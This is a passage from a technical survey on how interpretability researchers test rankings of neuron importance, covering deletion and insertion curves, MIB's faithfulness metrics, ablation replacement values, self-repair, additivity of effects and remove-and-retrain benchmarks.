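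In another experiment, Dalvi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read a word's part of speech from the translation network's neurons, then ranked the neurons by the classifier's weights. On English words, the classifier was 69.8% accurate with only the top 10% of neurons, 15.8% with the bottom 10% and 93.5% with all of them. These figures are points on an insertion curve for the classifier, not for the translation network. Removing neurons from the translation network in this order did less damage than removing them in the order of the cross-network ranking. So a ranking that was good for predicting parts of speech wasn't the best guide to what translation depended on.

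In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) reported the largest early gap between a ranking and random choice. They ranked all 17,216 filters that precede the output layer of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, and replaced the output of each removed filter with its mean. Accuracy fell from 74% to 38% when they removed the top 10 filters, to 8% with the top 20 removed, and to chance with the top 30 removed. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. A ranking by conductance needed about twice as many removals to reduce accuracy by a similar amount.

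Their score is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. If $V(S)$ is the network's accuracy with only the filters in $S$ intact, filter $i$ scores

$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[V(S_\pi^i\cup\{i\})-V(S_\pi^i)\big]$$

where $\pi$ is a random order of the filters and $S_\pi^i$ is the set of filters that come before $i$ in it. To estimate this, Ghorbani and Zou remove filters one at a time in many random orders and average the drop in accuracy that each filter causes. They stop each run once accuracy falls below a threshold, since further removals hardly matter by then.

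Their scores are therefore average drops along many random deletion curves, cut off before the network fails completely. Unsurprisingly, they do well on a deletion curve that uses accuracy and the same mean replacement, while conductance has no such match with the test. The comparison shows that Shapley values are better for finding a few filters whose deletion will break this network, but not that they measure importance better in general.

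The 30 filters are necessary but far from sufficient for the network's accuracy. The shortcut of stopping each run early relies on accuracy being close to zero when only a small subset of filters is intact. An insertion curve would therefore stay near zero at 30 filters.

Ghorbani and Zou also ranked filters for single classes, after excluding the 20% that contributed most to overall accuracy. For images of carousels, removing the top 10 filters reduced accuracy to 20% when they were ranked by Shapley values and to 64% when they were ranked by conductance. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 8% and 40%, respectively. Removing class-specific filters left the network's overall accuracy intact, much as removing Zhou and colleagues' bed unit had.

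Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, drew curves for individual predictions. They scored the filters of a VGG-16 network by layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique from which RelP descends. Working on one layer at a time, they set filters to zero from most to least relevant, then in reverse order. Most filters had no effect on a given prediction. In one late layer with 512 filters, an average of 58 accounted for 85% of the total relevance, and 100 for 95%. Removing filters with negative scores usually made the network more confident, because those filters had counted against the predicted class. An insertion curve can therefore rise above 1, which means the network does better without some of its units than with all of them.

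### Faithfulness and its area in MIB

These experiments used different outputs, group sizes and comparisons, so their results are hard to compare. In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard insertion curve for comparing methods of finding circuits in language models. A circuit is the subset of a model's components, or of the connections between them, that carries out a particular behaviour.

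Each test item in MIB is a pair of prompts. In the arithmetic task, for example, the original prompt may ask for the sum of 27 and 64 and the contrasting prompt for the sum of 42 and 29. The measured output $m$ is the model's logit for 91 minus its logit for 71, a logit being the raw score that a language model gives a candidate next word. Everything outside the circuit $\mathcal{C}$ takes its activation from the contrasting prompt. Faithfulness is then

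$$f(\mathcal{C})=\frac{m(\mathcal{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N})-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ the empty circuit. This is the insertion formula from above with counterfactual ablation.

Suppose that $m$ is 6 for the full model and −6 for the empty circuit, which behaves as if it had been given the contrasting prompt. A circuit with $m=3$ has a faithfulness of $9/12$, or 0.75. A circuit with $m=0$ scores the two answers equally and has a faithfulness of 0.5. A circuit with $m=18$ favors the right answer by three times the full model's margin and has a faithfulness of 2.

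Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness for circuits containing 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model's connections. A component counts as all of its outgoing connections. If a component has 1,000 output dimensions, including one of them counts as a thousandth of each connection. This puts circuits made of whole components, single dimensions and individual connections on one scale.

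They then calculate two areas with the trapezoid rule. The integrated circuit performance ratio, or CPR, is the area under the faithfulness curve, and the integrated circuit-model distance, or CMD, is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1:

$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(\mathcal{C}_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 \lvert 1-f(\mathcal{C}_k)\rvert\,dk$$

where $\mathcal{C}_k$ is the circuit that contains a proportion $k$ of the model. Higher is better for CPR, and zero is best for CMD. A ranking whose circuits match the full model at every size would have a CPR of about 1 and a CMD of 0.

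Mueller and colleagues use two areas because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some want to find the components that help the model do a task, while others want every component that affects the task, including those that push towards the wrong answer. CPR suits the first goal, so they build MIB's circuits for CPR from the highest scores. For CMD, they use the highest absolute scores, which can bring strongly harmful components into the circuit early. The two areas can therefore come from different orders of the same scores.

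MIB has no matching deletion curve. Some researchers had measured how well the model performs without the circuit, to check that the circuit contains everything relevant. Mueller and colleagues doubt that this works, because it is easy to damage a model's performance without ablating the whole circuit. In the toy network, removing $u_1$ and $u_2$ cuts the output by two-thirds even though $u_3$, which also contributes, is still there. A steep deletion curve therefore shows only that a ranking found some of what the model needed.

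Other researchers have since adopted the area under the faithfulness curve. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that compared circuit-finding methods by this measure.

### Two flaws in CPR, and compactness

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora et al., September 2026) points out two problems with CPR. The first is that CPR tests circuits at roughly logarithmically spaced sizes, most of them small, but computes the area on a linear scale. The interval from 50% to 100% of the model therefore makes up half of the total width, while all the circuits up to 10%, the ones small enough to study, share less than a tenth.

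A random order benefits from this. It typically recovers almost nothing until the circuit is very large, but at 100% the circuit is the whole model and faithfulness is 1 by definition. The trapezoid rule draws a straight line from 0 at 50% to 1 at 100%, and the triangle under that line has an area of

$$(1-0.5)\times\frac{0+1}{2}=0.25$$

The random orders that Mueller and colleagues tested had CPRs between 0.25 and 0.32, so a method with a CPR of 0.3 does no better than chance.

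The other flaw is that the logit difference has no upper limit, so faithfulness far above 1 at some sizes can offset failure at others. In September 2026, the leading entry on MIB's leaderboard had an average CPR of 5.6, although exact agreement with the model would give 1. The leaderboard also reports a score that maps each CPR to a value between 0 and 1 before averaging over models and tasks. This stops one task from dominating the average, but each CPR already combines results from all sizes, so the score can't reveal a failure within a single curve.

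Arora and colleagues proposed a measure called compactness to deal with both problems. It replaces faithfulness with the share of test items on which the circuit gives the original prompt's answer a higher logit than the contrasting prompt's answer. This share, $\mathrm{IIA}(k)$, or interchange intervention accuracy, cannot exceed 1. Compactness is its average height on a logarithmic scale of circuit size:

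$$\mathrm{Compactness}=\frac{1}{\log k_n-\log k_1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(\log k_{i+1}-\log k_i)\,\frac{\mathrm{IIA}(k_i)+\mathrm{IIA}(k_{i+1})}{2}$$

where $k_1,\dots,k_n$ are the circuit sizes in increasing order. On MIB's grid, circuits between 0.1% and 1% of the model now make up a third of the width, and the interval from 50% to 100% only a tenth.

Four made-up curves show how the measures differ. The compactness figures assume that the circuit always picks the wrong answer at a faithfulness of 0 and the right one at 1 or more.

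| Faithfulness on MIB's grid | CPR | CMD | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at every size | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 up to 10%, then 1 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 0 up to 10%, 3 at 20% and 50%, 1 at 100% | 2.05 | 1.35 | 0.28 |
| 0 up to 50%, 1 at 100% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

The curve that overshoots has the best CPR score of the four, although its circuits recover nothing at any size up to 10%. CMD penalises the overshoot heavily, but it uses the same linear scale as CPR, so the curve that fails up to 10% and matches the model afterwards gets a good score. Compactness penalises both curves for failing at small sizes but does not distinguish between them, because it ignores how strongly a circuit favours the right answer.

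Ignoring that strength also means that compactness misses partial effects. Restoring a unit may move the model halfway towards the right answer without changing which answer is ahead, and compactness does not count this. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the logit difference is better at detecting such effects. The logarithmic scale gives more weight to small sizes, which suits a researcher who wants a circuit small enough to inspect. Someone who wants to remove half of a model with little loss would care more about the large sizes.

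The choice of measure can change which method looks better. Arora and colleagues found that masks trained for one fixed circuit size did very well on CPR but had lower compactness than gradient × activation. Their own method trains a single ranking on circuits of randomly chosen sizes, and drawing small sizes more often raised its compactness and lowered its CPR.

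## How the replacement value and unit interactions change the result

Both the replacement value and the way the remaining units respond when others are missing can change which ranking looks best on a deletion or insertion curve.

### Two neurons under three kinds of ablation

Suppose a language model has to choose between "are" and "is". Neuron A's activation averages 8, rising to 9 after a plural subject and falling to 7 after a singular one. It adds 3 × (activation − 8) to the model's preference for "are". Neuron B's activation averages 0, rising to 2 after a plural subject and falling to −2 after a singular one. It adds 2.5 × activation to the same preference. The table shows how far the preference for "are" falls on a plural prompt when a researcher ablates each neuron.

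| Ablation | Replacement for A | Drop for A | Replacement for B | Drop for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 27 | 0 | 5 |
| Mean | 8 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Counterfactual | 7 | 6 | −2 | 10 |

Mean ablation removes the information about whether the subject is plural. Counterfactual ablation replaces it with the wrong information, which doubles both drops. B ranks above A in both cases. Zero ablation has the same effect on B as mean ablation, but it pushes A far below any value that A takes on a real prompt, so A ranks first.

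A large effect under zero ablation is sometimes correct. A third neuron might have an activation of 8 on every prompt of this kind because it signals that a verb comes next. Mean and counterfactual ablation would leave it at 8 and show no effect, whereas zero ablation would remove the signal. Whether the neuron should count depends on whether the task includes predicting that a verb comes next, or only choosing its form.

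### Damage from unusual activations

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways ablation can harm a model. Deletion is the loss of the unit's information. Spoofing happens because the replacement value is itself a signal to later layers. It may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with the other activations in a way that never occurred in training.

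For example, a later ReLU neuron might compute $\max(4-h,0)$, where $h$ is the activation of neuron A. On every real prompt, $h$ stays between 7 and 9, so the later neuron outputs 0. Zero ablation of A sets $h$ to 0, which raises the later neuron's activation to 4 and adds its output vector, scaled by 4, to the residual stream. Because this neuron was always inactive during training, its output vector was not trained to be useful or harmless. The resulting damage is unrelated to A's role in choosing the verb.

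Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all replacement values on one scale. A dose of +1 is the unit's activation on the real prompt, −1 its activation on the contrasting prompt, and 0 the midpoint. With $m$ for the midpoint and $\Delta$ for the contrasting activation minus the real one, a replacement value $v$ has the dose

$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

For neuron A, $m=8$ and $\Delta=-2$, so zero ablation gives a dose of −8. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose can be extreme when the unit's activations barely differ between the two prompts in a pair. Ahmad and colleagues measured mean-ablation doses as large as 5.1 in absolute value. Once the researcher has chosen a method, the data determine the dose, which differs from prompt to prompt.

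The mean can also be a value that a neuron rarely takes. If its activations cluster around 2 and 10, the mean may be 6. In 2024, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama proposed using the most common activation instead in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. Their "peak" ablation sorts a neuron's activations into narrow bins and uses the centre of the fullest one. They removed random neurons from the attention layers of four models, so the experiment tested replacement values, not rankings. The table gives accuracy with half of the neurons in those layers removed.

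| Replacement | Mistral 7B (text) | ViT (images) |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 60.1% | 80.3% |
| Peak | 51.3% | 47.7% |
| Mean | 49.7% | 48.7% |
| Zero | 48.0% | 48.7% |
| Activations from random inputs | 17.9–27.0% | 39.3% |

Peak, mean and zero ablation gave similar results because most of these neurons have activations centred on zero. Replacing activations with those from random inputs did much more damage, at least to the text model. These inputs were random characters, random tokens, generated text or random pixels, so the replacement activations varied widely and were unrelated to the rest of the input. Peak ablation did not always do the least damage. With 90% of the neurons removed from RoBERTa, another text model, accuracy was 6.4% with peak ablation and 11.2% with zero ablation.

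Li and Janson choose the replacement by optimisation. Their optimal ablation uses the constant

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{L}\big(F(x;\,y\leftarrow a),\,F(x)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the distance between the ablated model's predictions and the original ones. In practice, they start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent.

No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower expected loss than optimal ablation. If a method draws replacement values at random, its expected loss is an average of the losses from the constants it might draw, which cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Zero, mean and optimal ablation all remove all the information the unit carried about the input, so any loss from zero or mean ablation beyond that of optimal ablation must come from spoofing.

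Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 Small with indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model should complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". They ablated attention heads, which move information between word positions, and whole MLP blocks. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation and 88.9% of the loss from counterfactual ablation. So most of the damage from zero and mean ablation came from spoofing.

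The order of the components changed too. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.590 for zero ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.907 for optimal ablation. These figures do not apply directly to neurons, because the output of a head or block is a vector with many numbers to set. Optimal ablation is also hard to use for ablation curves, because the best constants depend on which other units are missing, so a researcher would have to refit them at every group size.

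### How far the choice moves a score

Li and Janson's comparison concerns single components. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied what happens to the score of a whole circuit. They list six choices that define an ablation experiment:

- how finely to divide the model into components;
- whether to ablate components or the connections between them;
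- the replacement value;
- whether to treat word positions separately;
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one;
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it.

They compared the methods of seven earlier works, and each differed from all the others in at least one of these choices.

Miller and colleagues mainly tested the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had found by hand in GPT-2. When Wang and colleagues ablated the components outside the circuit, replacing their activations with means from sentences with three unrelated names, the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference between the two names. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and varied the test. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially, and also treating word positions separately pushed the median well above 100%. Counterfactual ablation,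 which they call resample ablation, gave lower scores than mean ablation. Some combinations scored below 0%, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name the higher logit.

Computing the mean over a larger dataset also gave higher scores. The order of averaging mattered too. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.4. Dividing the averages gives 83%, but dividing prompt by prompt and then averaging gives 238%, because the second prompt's small denominator gives it a score of 400%. Wang and colleagues had used the first method. When Miller and colleagues switched to the second, the IOI score rose substantially, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

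The replacement value strongly affected the results for another circuit, which names the sport an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model gave about 33% accuracy among three sports, which is chance. Counterfactual ablation gave 0%, because the replacement activations came from athletes in a different sport and pointed to the wrong answer. The circuit itself also scored 0% under counterfactual ablation but did much better under mean ablation. This does not refute the original claim about the circuit, because that work aimed to find where the model recalls the fact, not everything the task needs.

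The correct circuit can depend on the replacement value, as shown by a small transformer that runs a known program. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The connection is therefore necessary under zero ablation but not under counterfactual ablation, which replaces its signal with an identical one. An earlier benchmark counted this connection as part of the true circuit but tested three discovery methods that used or approximated counterfactual ablation, and none fully recovered that circuit. When Miller and colleagues compared the methods' results with the circuit that is correct under counterfactual ablation, all three recovered it perfectly.

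Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, credit Miller and colleagues (2024) with showing that the choice of ablation method can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. The 2024 paper reports large changes in the scores of fixed circuits but no such reversal. It shows the weaker result that scores from different protocols are not comparable.

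Some findings hold when the replacement value changes. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used attribution patching to rank neurons for 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They then replaced the activations of the top 0.1% of neurons for one task with those from a contrasting prompt and tested the model on other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks in the same broad domain, such as language or social reasoning, and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Mean and zero ablation gave similar results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also found that mean and zero ablation broadly agreed for circuits made of neurons.

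Han and colleagues' result is consistent with the IOI results. They were looking for a tenfold contrast between two groups of tasks, which can remain even if the replacement value shifts both numbers. A faithfulness score of 87% is a single number, so any such shift changes it directly. A comparison of two attribution methods is between these cases in sensitivity, and is reliable only if the gap between the methods is larger than the change caused by another reasonable replacement value.

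### Self-repair

Even with a good replacement value, ablation can understate what a unit does. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found this in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. The researchers measured each layer's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer when the rest of the network stays fixed. They then replaced the layer's activations with those from other prompts and measured the total change in that logit. For most layers and prompts, the total change was smaller than the direct effect, although they had expected it to be at least as large because ablation should also disrupt later layers.

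When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, later layers partly compensated. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together reversed about 70% of the drop in that logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair after ablating single attention heads in several model families, on ordinary training text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct word's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the head's original direct effect, in which case ablation improved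 the prediction.

They attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to the normalisation layer just before the logits. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream smaller, so dividing by its size makes everything left in it count for more. If the divisor is $S$ before ablation and $S'$ afterwards, the change in the logit due to this step is

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

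where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. With a logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a divisor ratio of 1.02, the logit falls by only 0.21. With a ratio of 1.05 it rises by 0.225, even though the head was helping. Rushing and Nanda observed such rises under zero ablation in a last-layer head for which normalisation was the only possible source of repair. The replacement value therefore affects how much self-repair a researcher sees.

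Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what looks like repair after ablation is a process already running in the intact model. They studied true-or-false judgements in four language models, where one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They varied the dose to those neurons and measured the contributions of 81 downstream neurons and other internal directions. For 68 of the 81, the contribution changed roughly linearly with the dose. Of these, 52 were counterweights, which push against the main neurons' signal in proportion to its strength. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, which looks like compensation. The evidence comes from one task and directions chosen for their links to words such as "true" and "false", and it does not rule out backups that become active only after ablation.

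A counterweight can make the deletion and insertion curves favour opposite rankings. For example, if unit P adds 4 to the output, unit Q adds 2, and a counterweight subtracts 0.7 times whatever P adds, the intact output is $4+2-2.8=3.2$. Zero ablation of P lowers the output by 1.2, and zero ablation of Q lowers it by 2. The deletion curve therefore falls faster at first if Q is ablated first, so a ranking scores better for placing Q above P, although P adds twice as much. On the insertion curve, with everything else ablated, restoring Q alone gives 63% of the intact output, while restoring P alone gives an output of 4, or 125%, so counterweights are one way faithfulness can rise above 1.

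### Whether single effects add up

A ranking scores each unit separately, but a deletion curve removes units together. The effect of removing several units equals the sum of their individual effects only if the units don't interact. In the toy network with two backups, removing either backup alone has an effect of 0, but removing both has an effect of 1.

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, tested pairs of MLP neurons for this. If $\Delta F_i$ and $\Delta F_j$ are the changes in output from ablating neurons $i$ and $j$ separately, and $\Delta F_{ij}$ the change from ablating both, the relative error is

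$$\epsilon_{ij}=\frac{|\Delta F_{ij}-\Delta F_i-\Delta F_j|}{|\Delta F_{ij}|}$$

An error of zero means that the effects add exactly. If one neuron alone lowers the output by 1, another alone lowers it by 2, and the two together lower it by 4, the error is 0.25. Liu and colleagues call additivity the narrow-width approximation, because they expect it to hold when a small share of the neurons controls a behaviour and each has a small effect relative to the total. They tested all 105 pairs of the 15 highest-ranked neurons in each of four models.

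| Model | Average single effect | Error, same layer | Error, different layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.559 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.186 | 0.064 | 0.259 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.028 | 1.48 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.069 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

In the last two models, the effects of ablating single neurons were too small to distinguish from numerical noise, so the errors can't be used to measure interactions. The comparison is clearest in Llama, where errors were four times as large for neurons in different layers as for neurons in the same layer. Neurons in the same layer receive the same input, so ablating one does not change another's activation, whereas ablating a neuron in an earlier layer changes the input to later ones.

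Additivity within a layer, which Liu and colleagues call exact, is exact only for the layer's own output, because later layers can still combine two neurons nonlinearly. The backups in the toy network could be in the same layer and their error would still be 1. The test is also likely to miss such pairs. For Qwen3-4B, the reported averages include only pairs in which at least one neuron had an effect above 0.5 by itself, which excludes perfect backups. The small errors show that neurons with strong individual effects barely interact in that model, but they do not show that redundancy is rare.

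*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) measured the joint effects of selected neurons in three language models. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs departed clearly from additivity, but larger subsets consistently had a smaller joint effect than the sum of their single effects. A scaled sum of the single effects explained 84% to 90% of the variation in the joint effects. The scale factor was about 0.8, so single effects that added up to 10 typically produced a joint effect of about 8. Summed scores would therefore put these subsets in roughly the right order but overstate their effects.

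Depth can make the problem worse. *Hypothesis Generation and Semantic Attribution in Inverse Perturbation Modeling* (2026) compared conductance with the effect of deleting individual messages passed from one layer to the next. The typical ratio between the two stayed near 1 throughout the network, but conductance became a poorer predictor of individual deletion effects. The share of variation in those effects that it accounted for fell from 96% at the first step to 17% at the fourth, and the median departure from additivity rose from 0.007 to 0.097.

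### What a benchmark should report

Miller and colleagues recommend describing the full ablation procedure and stating which task the circuit should perform. For a neuron ranking, this means giving the replacement value, the dataset and number of examples behind any mean, and the rule for pairing prompts in counterfactual ablation. It also means saying whether the test treats word positions separately and whether it averages before or after dividing. Seth and colleagues point out that each research codebase builds in its own ablation method, so readers can't compare scores across papers without these details. Their toolkit reports several complementary checks instead of one faithfulness score.

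The rescaled curve should be reported with the raw outputs of the intact and fully ablated networks, because the percentages are unstable when those outputs are close. Miller and colleagues also ask for worst-case results alongside the average, since a circuit can match the model on average by overshooting on some prompts and failing on others. A curve for units ablated in random order, preferably matched by layer, shows how much damage the replacement value does on its own.

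A comparison of attribution methods is easier to interpret if it is repeated with a second replacement value, which shows whether the same method still performs best. It also helps to compare the effect of ablating the top units together with the sum of their individual effects, which shows how much the units interact. A joint effect well above the sum suggests that some units back up others, while one well below it suggests that their effects overlap.

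## Removing or selecting units and then retraining

A better replacement value reduces the damage from unusual activations, but the rest of the network still has to run without units it was trained with. Retraining the remaining weights lets the network adjust, so any drop in performance that remains is not due to unusual activations.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced remove-and-retrain (ROAR) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* to test rankings of pixels. They ranked the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked share with an average colour, and trained new networks from random starting weights on the altered images. A better ranking should make the new networks less accurate. As controls, they removed pixels chosen at random or by an edge detector, which does not use the model.

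Replacing a random 90% of pixels cut the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier from 76.7% to 0.5%, but networks trained on such images reached 63.5%. More than four-fifths of the original drop therefore came from the unfamiliarity of the images, not from lost information. Rankings by plain gradients and by integrated gradients seemed to work when tested without retraining, but after retraining they did no better than a random ranking.

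### Adapting the test to units

For units, the test has four steps:

1. Rank the units with each attribution method, averaging the scores over many inputs.
2. Delete the top $k$ units permanently.
3. Train the remaining weights, with the same data and schedule for every ranking.
4. Compare the lasting loss with the loss from deleting $k$ random units from the same layers, over several runs.

Keep-and-retrain does the reverse, keeping only the top $k$ units before retraining. Hooker and colleagues found that the pixel version separated good rankings from bad ones much less clearly than removal did.

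Step 3 is harder for units than for pixels because a pixel has a fixed place in the image before training, while a unit has no role until the network learns one. Deleting either unit 17 or unit 42 from a layer of 100 leaves the same architecture, with 99 units in that layer. If training then restarts from random weights, the two networks are interchangeable, and the test can detect only how many units each layer lost. Researchers therefore have to keep the trained weights. They can fine-tune the weights that remain after deletion, but the result then depends on the length of training and the learning rate. Freezing the network and training a new classifier on the selected units' activations takes less compute.

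Ablation tests whether the trained network uses a unit. Training a new classifier on the unit's activations tests whether the unit carries information about the class. Removing the unit and then retraining the network tests whether the network can learn to do without it. Suppose the last hidden layer of an image classifier has four units. A and B both detect wheels, but only A is connected to the output. C has the same activation on every image, and the output weights are tuned to it. D is the only unit that detects fur.

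| Unit | Ablate it | Train a classifier on it alone | Remove it and refit the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accuracy falls | Recognises wheels | No lasting loss, since B takes over |
| B | No change | Recognises wheels | No lasting loss |
| C | Accuracy falls | Learns nothing | No lasting loss, since a constant replaces it |
| D | Accuracy falls | Recognises fur | Lasting loss |

Only D looks important on all three tests. Removing A and B together would also cause a lasting loss, so remove-and-retrain can miss redundant units until all of them are removed. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for pixels and recommend measuring at several levels of removal.

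A loss of accuracy that persists after retraining does not prove that a ranking describes the original network either. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, give an example with two input features, in which the label always equals the first. If a model relies on the second feature, a faithful score ranks that feature highest, so it is removed first, and a retrained model can still predict the label perfectly from the first feature. A rule that always removes the first feature, without looking at the model, scores better on the test because it causes a larger loss after retraining.

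Song and colleagues also blurred the score maps of real image classifiers. Blurring cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the remove-and-retrain result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so removing a solid patch destroys more of it than removing scattered pixels. Units have no such neighbourhoods, but a ranking that happens to place redundant units next to one another would have a similar advantage.

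### The feature-selection test

Dhamdhere and colleagues used the new-classifier version to compare conductance with three other scores. They chose four sets of five ImageNet labels: five kinds of dog, five kinds of water vessel and two random sets. Each label had about 30 training images and 20 test images. For each method, they summed each filter's scores over each label's training images, took the $k$ filters with the highest totals for any label, and trained a simple linear classifier on those filters' activations. The table gives accuracy over the four sets. Guessing would give 20%.

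| Score | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 68.9% | 81.6% | 86.0% | 87.8% |
| Gradient × activation | 56.9% | 76.0% | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| Internal influence | 48.5% | 62.2% | 71.4% | 72.5% |
| Activation | 46.5% | 48.5% | 55.8% | 60.5% |

Gradient × activation had the highest correlation with single ablations, but here it did worse than conductance at every size. One possible reason is that filters that together saturate a later unit can be excellent evidence of the class, but only conductance assigns them importance. Activation probably does badly because it favours filters that are active on every image, which do not help to tell the labels apart.

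Conductance's 12-point lead with five filters is substantial, but its 3.4-point lead with twenty amounts to about a dozen test images. The results also varied between sets. With five filters, conductance reached 88.1% on one random set but only 48.8% on the water vessels. Internal influence did slightly better than conductance on the water vessels with fifteen filters.

Dhamdhere and colleagues assume that units important to a class should also predict it. But a filter can predict the class without affecting the network's output, as unit B does in the example above, so predicting the class does not show that a filter is important. Dhamdhere and colleagues also did not train a classifier on randomly chosen filters, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy comes from the rankings.

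In language models, a classifier can be accurate even when its neurons are chosen at random. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to recognise parts of speech from BERT's neurons. Accuracy was 81% with 30 random neurons and 91% to 95% with 30 chosen by four ranking methods. With 100 neurons, it was 92% for random selection and 95% to 98% for the ranking methods. The best ranking came from the weights of another linear classifier, so the test may have favoured that method because it resembled the classifiers being trained.

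In experiments on translation networks, Dalvi and colleagues found that training a new classifier can recover much of the accuracy lost when neurons are masked. When they masked all but 10% of the neurons, their original part-of-speech classifier for English was 54 points more accurate with the top-ranked neurons than with the bottom-ranked ones. When they trained new classifiers on the same selections, accuracy rose to 89.1% for the top 10% and 80.6% for the bottom 10%, a gap of 8.5 points. The low-ranked neurons carried much of the information, but the original classifier gave them little weight.

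Even that may overstate what the neurons encode about grammar. Tagging every word with its most common part of speech gives 91.6% accuracy on this task, so a classifier can score well just by recognising words.

### Encoded information and used information

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested whether the neurons that best reveal a property are also the ones that a model uses. They studied attributes such as tense, number and gender in a multilingual version of BERT, with 768 neurons per layer, and compared three rankings:

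- Linear ranks neurons by the weights of a linear classifier.
- Gaussian repeatedly adds the neuron that most improves a classifier that assumes bell-shaped activations.
- Probeless trains no classifier, and ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between, say, past and present tense.

They first paired each ranking with both classifiers, because a strong classifier can be accurate even with a weak ranking. For some attributes, the Gaussian classifier was more accurate with randomly ordered neurons, or even with a reversed ranking, than the linear classifier was with its own top neurons. When the classifier was held fixed, the Gaussian ranking was best for small sets of neurons.

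Next, they changed the neurons inside the model and observed which word it predicted. Setting neurons to zero achieved little. In most cases, they could zero about 400 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without affecting the error rate. So they shifted the top-ranked neurons from the average for one value of the attribute towards the average for another:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i+\alpha_i\,(q_i(z')-q_i(z))$$

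Here $q_i(z)$ is neuron $i$'s average activation on words with value $z$, such as present tense, and $z'$ is the new value. The step size $\alpha_i$ is larger for higher-ranked neurons. A shift succeeds if the model predicts the same word with a different value, such as "made" instead of "makes".

For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 neurons in the Probeless ranking succeeded for 37% of words, while zeroing them succeeded for none. The Gaussian ranking, the best at classification with few neurons, was usually the worst here. For English tense in layer 2, its success rate levelled off at 26% after 150 neurons, whereas Probeless reached 38% with 30.

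This is good evidence that the information a model encodes differs from the information it uses, but the test favours Probeless. Probeless ranks neurons by the difference between averages, and the intervention moves each neuron in proportion to the same difference. The neurons it ranks highest are therefore changed more than the same number of neurons chosen by another ranking. Comparing Linear with Gaussian is fairer because neither has this advantage, and Linear usually did better.

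### Does the ranking still matter after fine-tuning?

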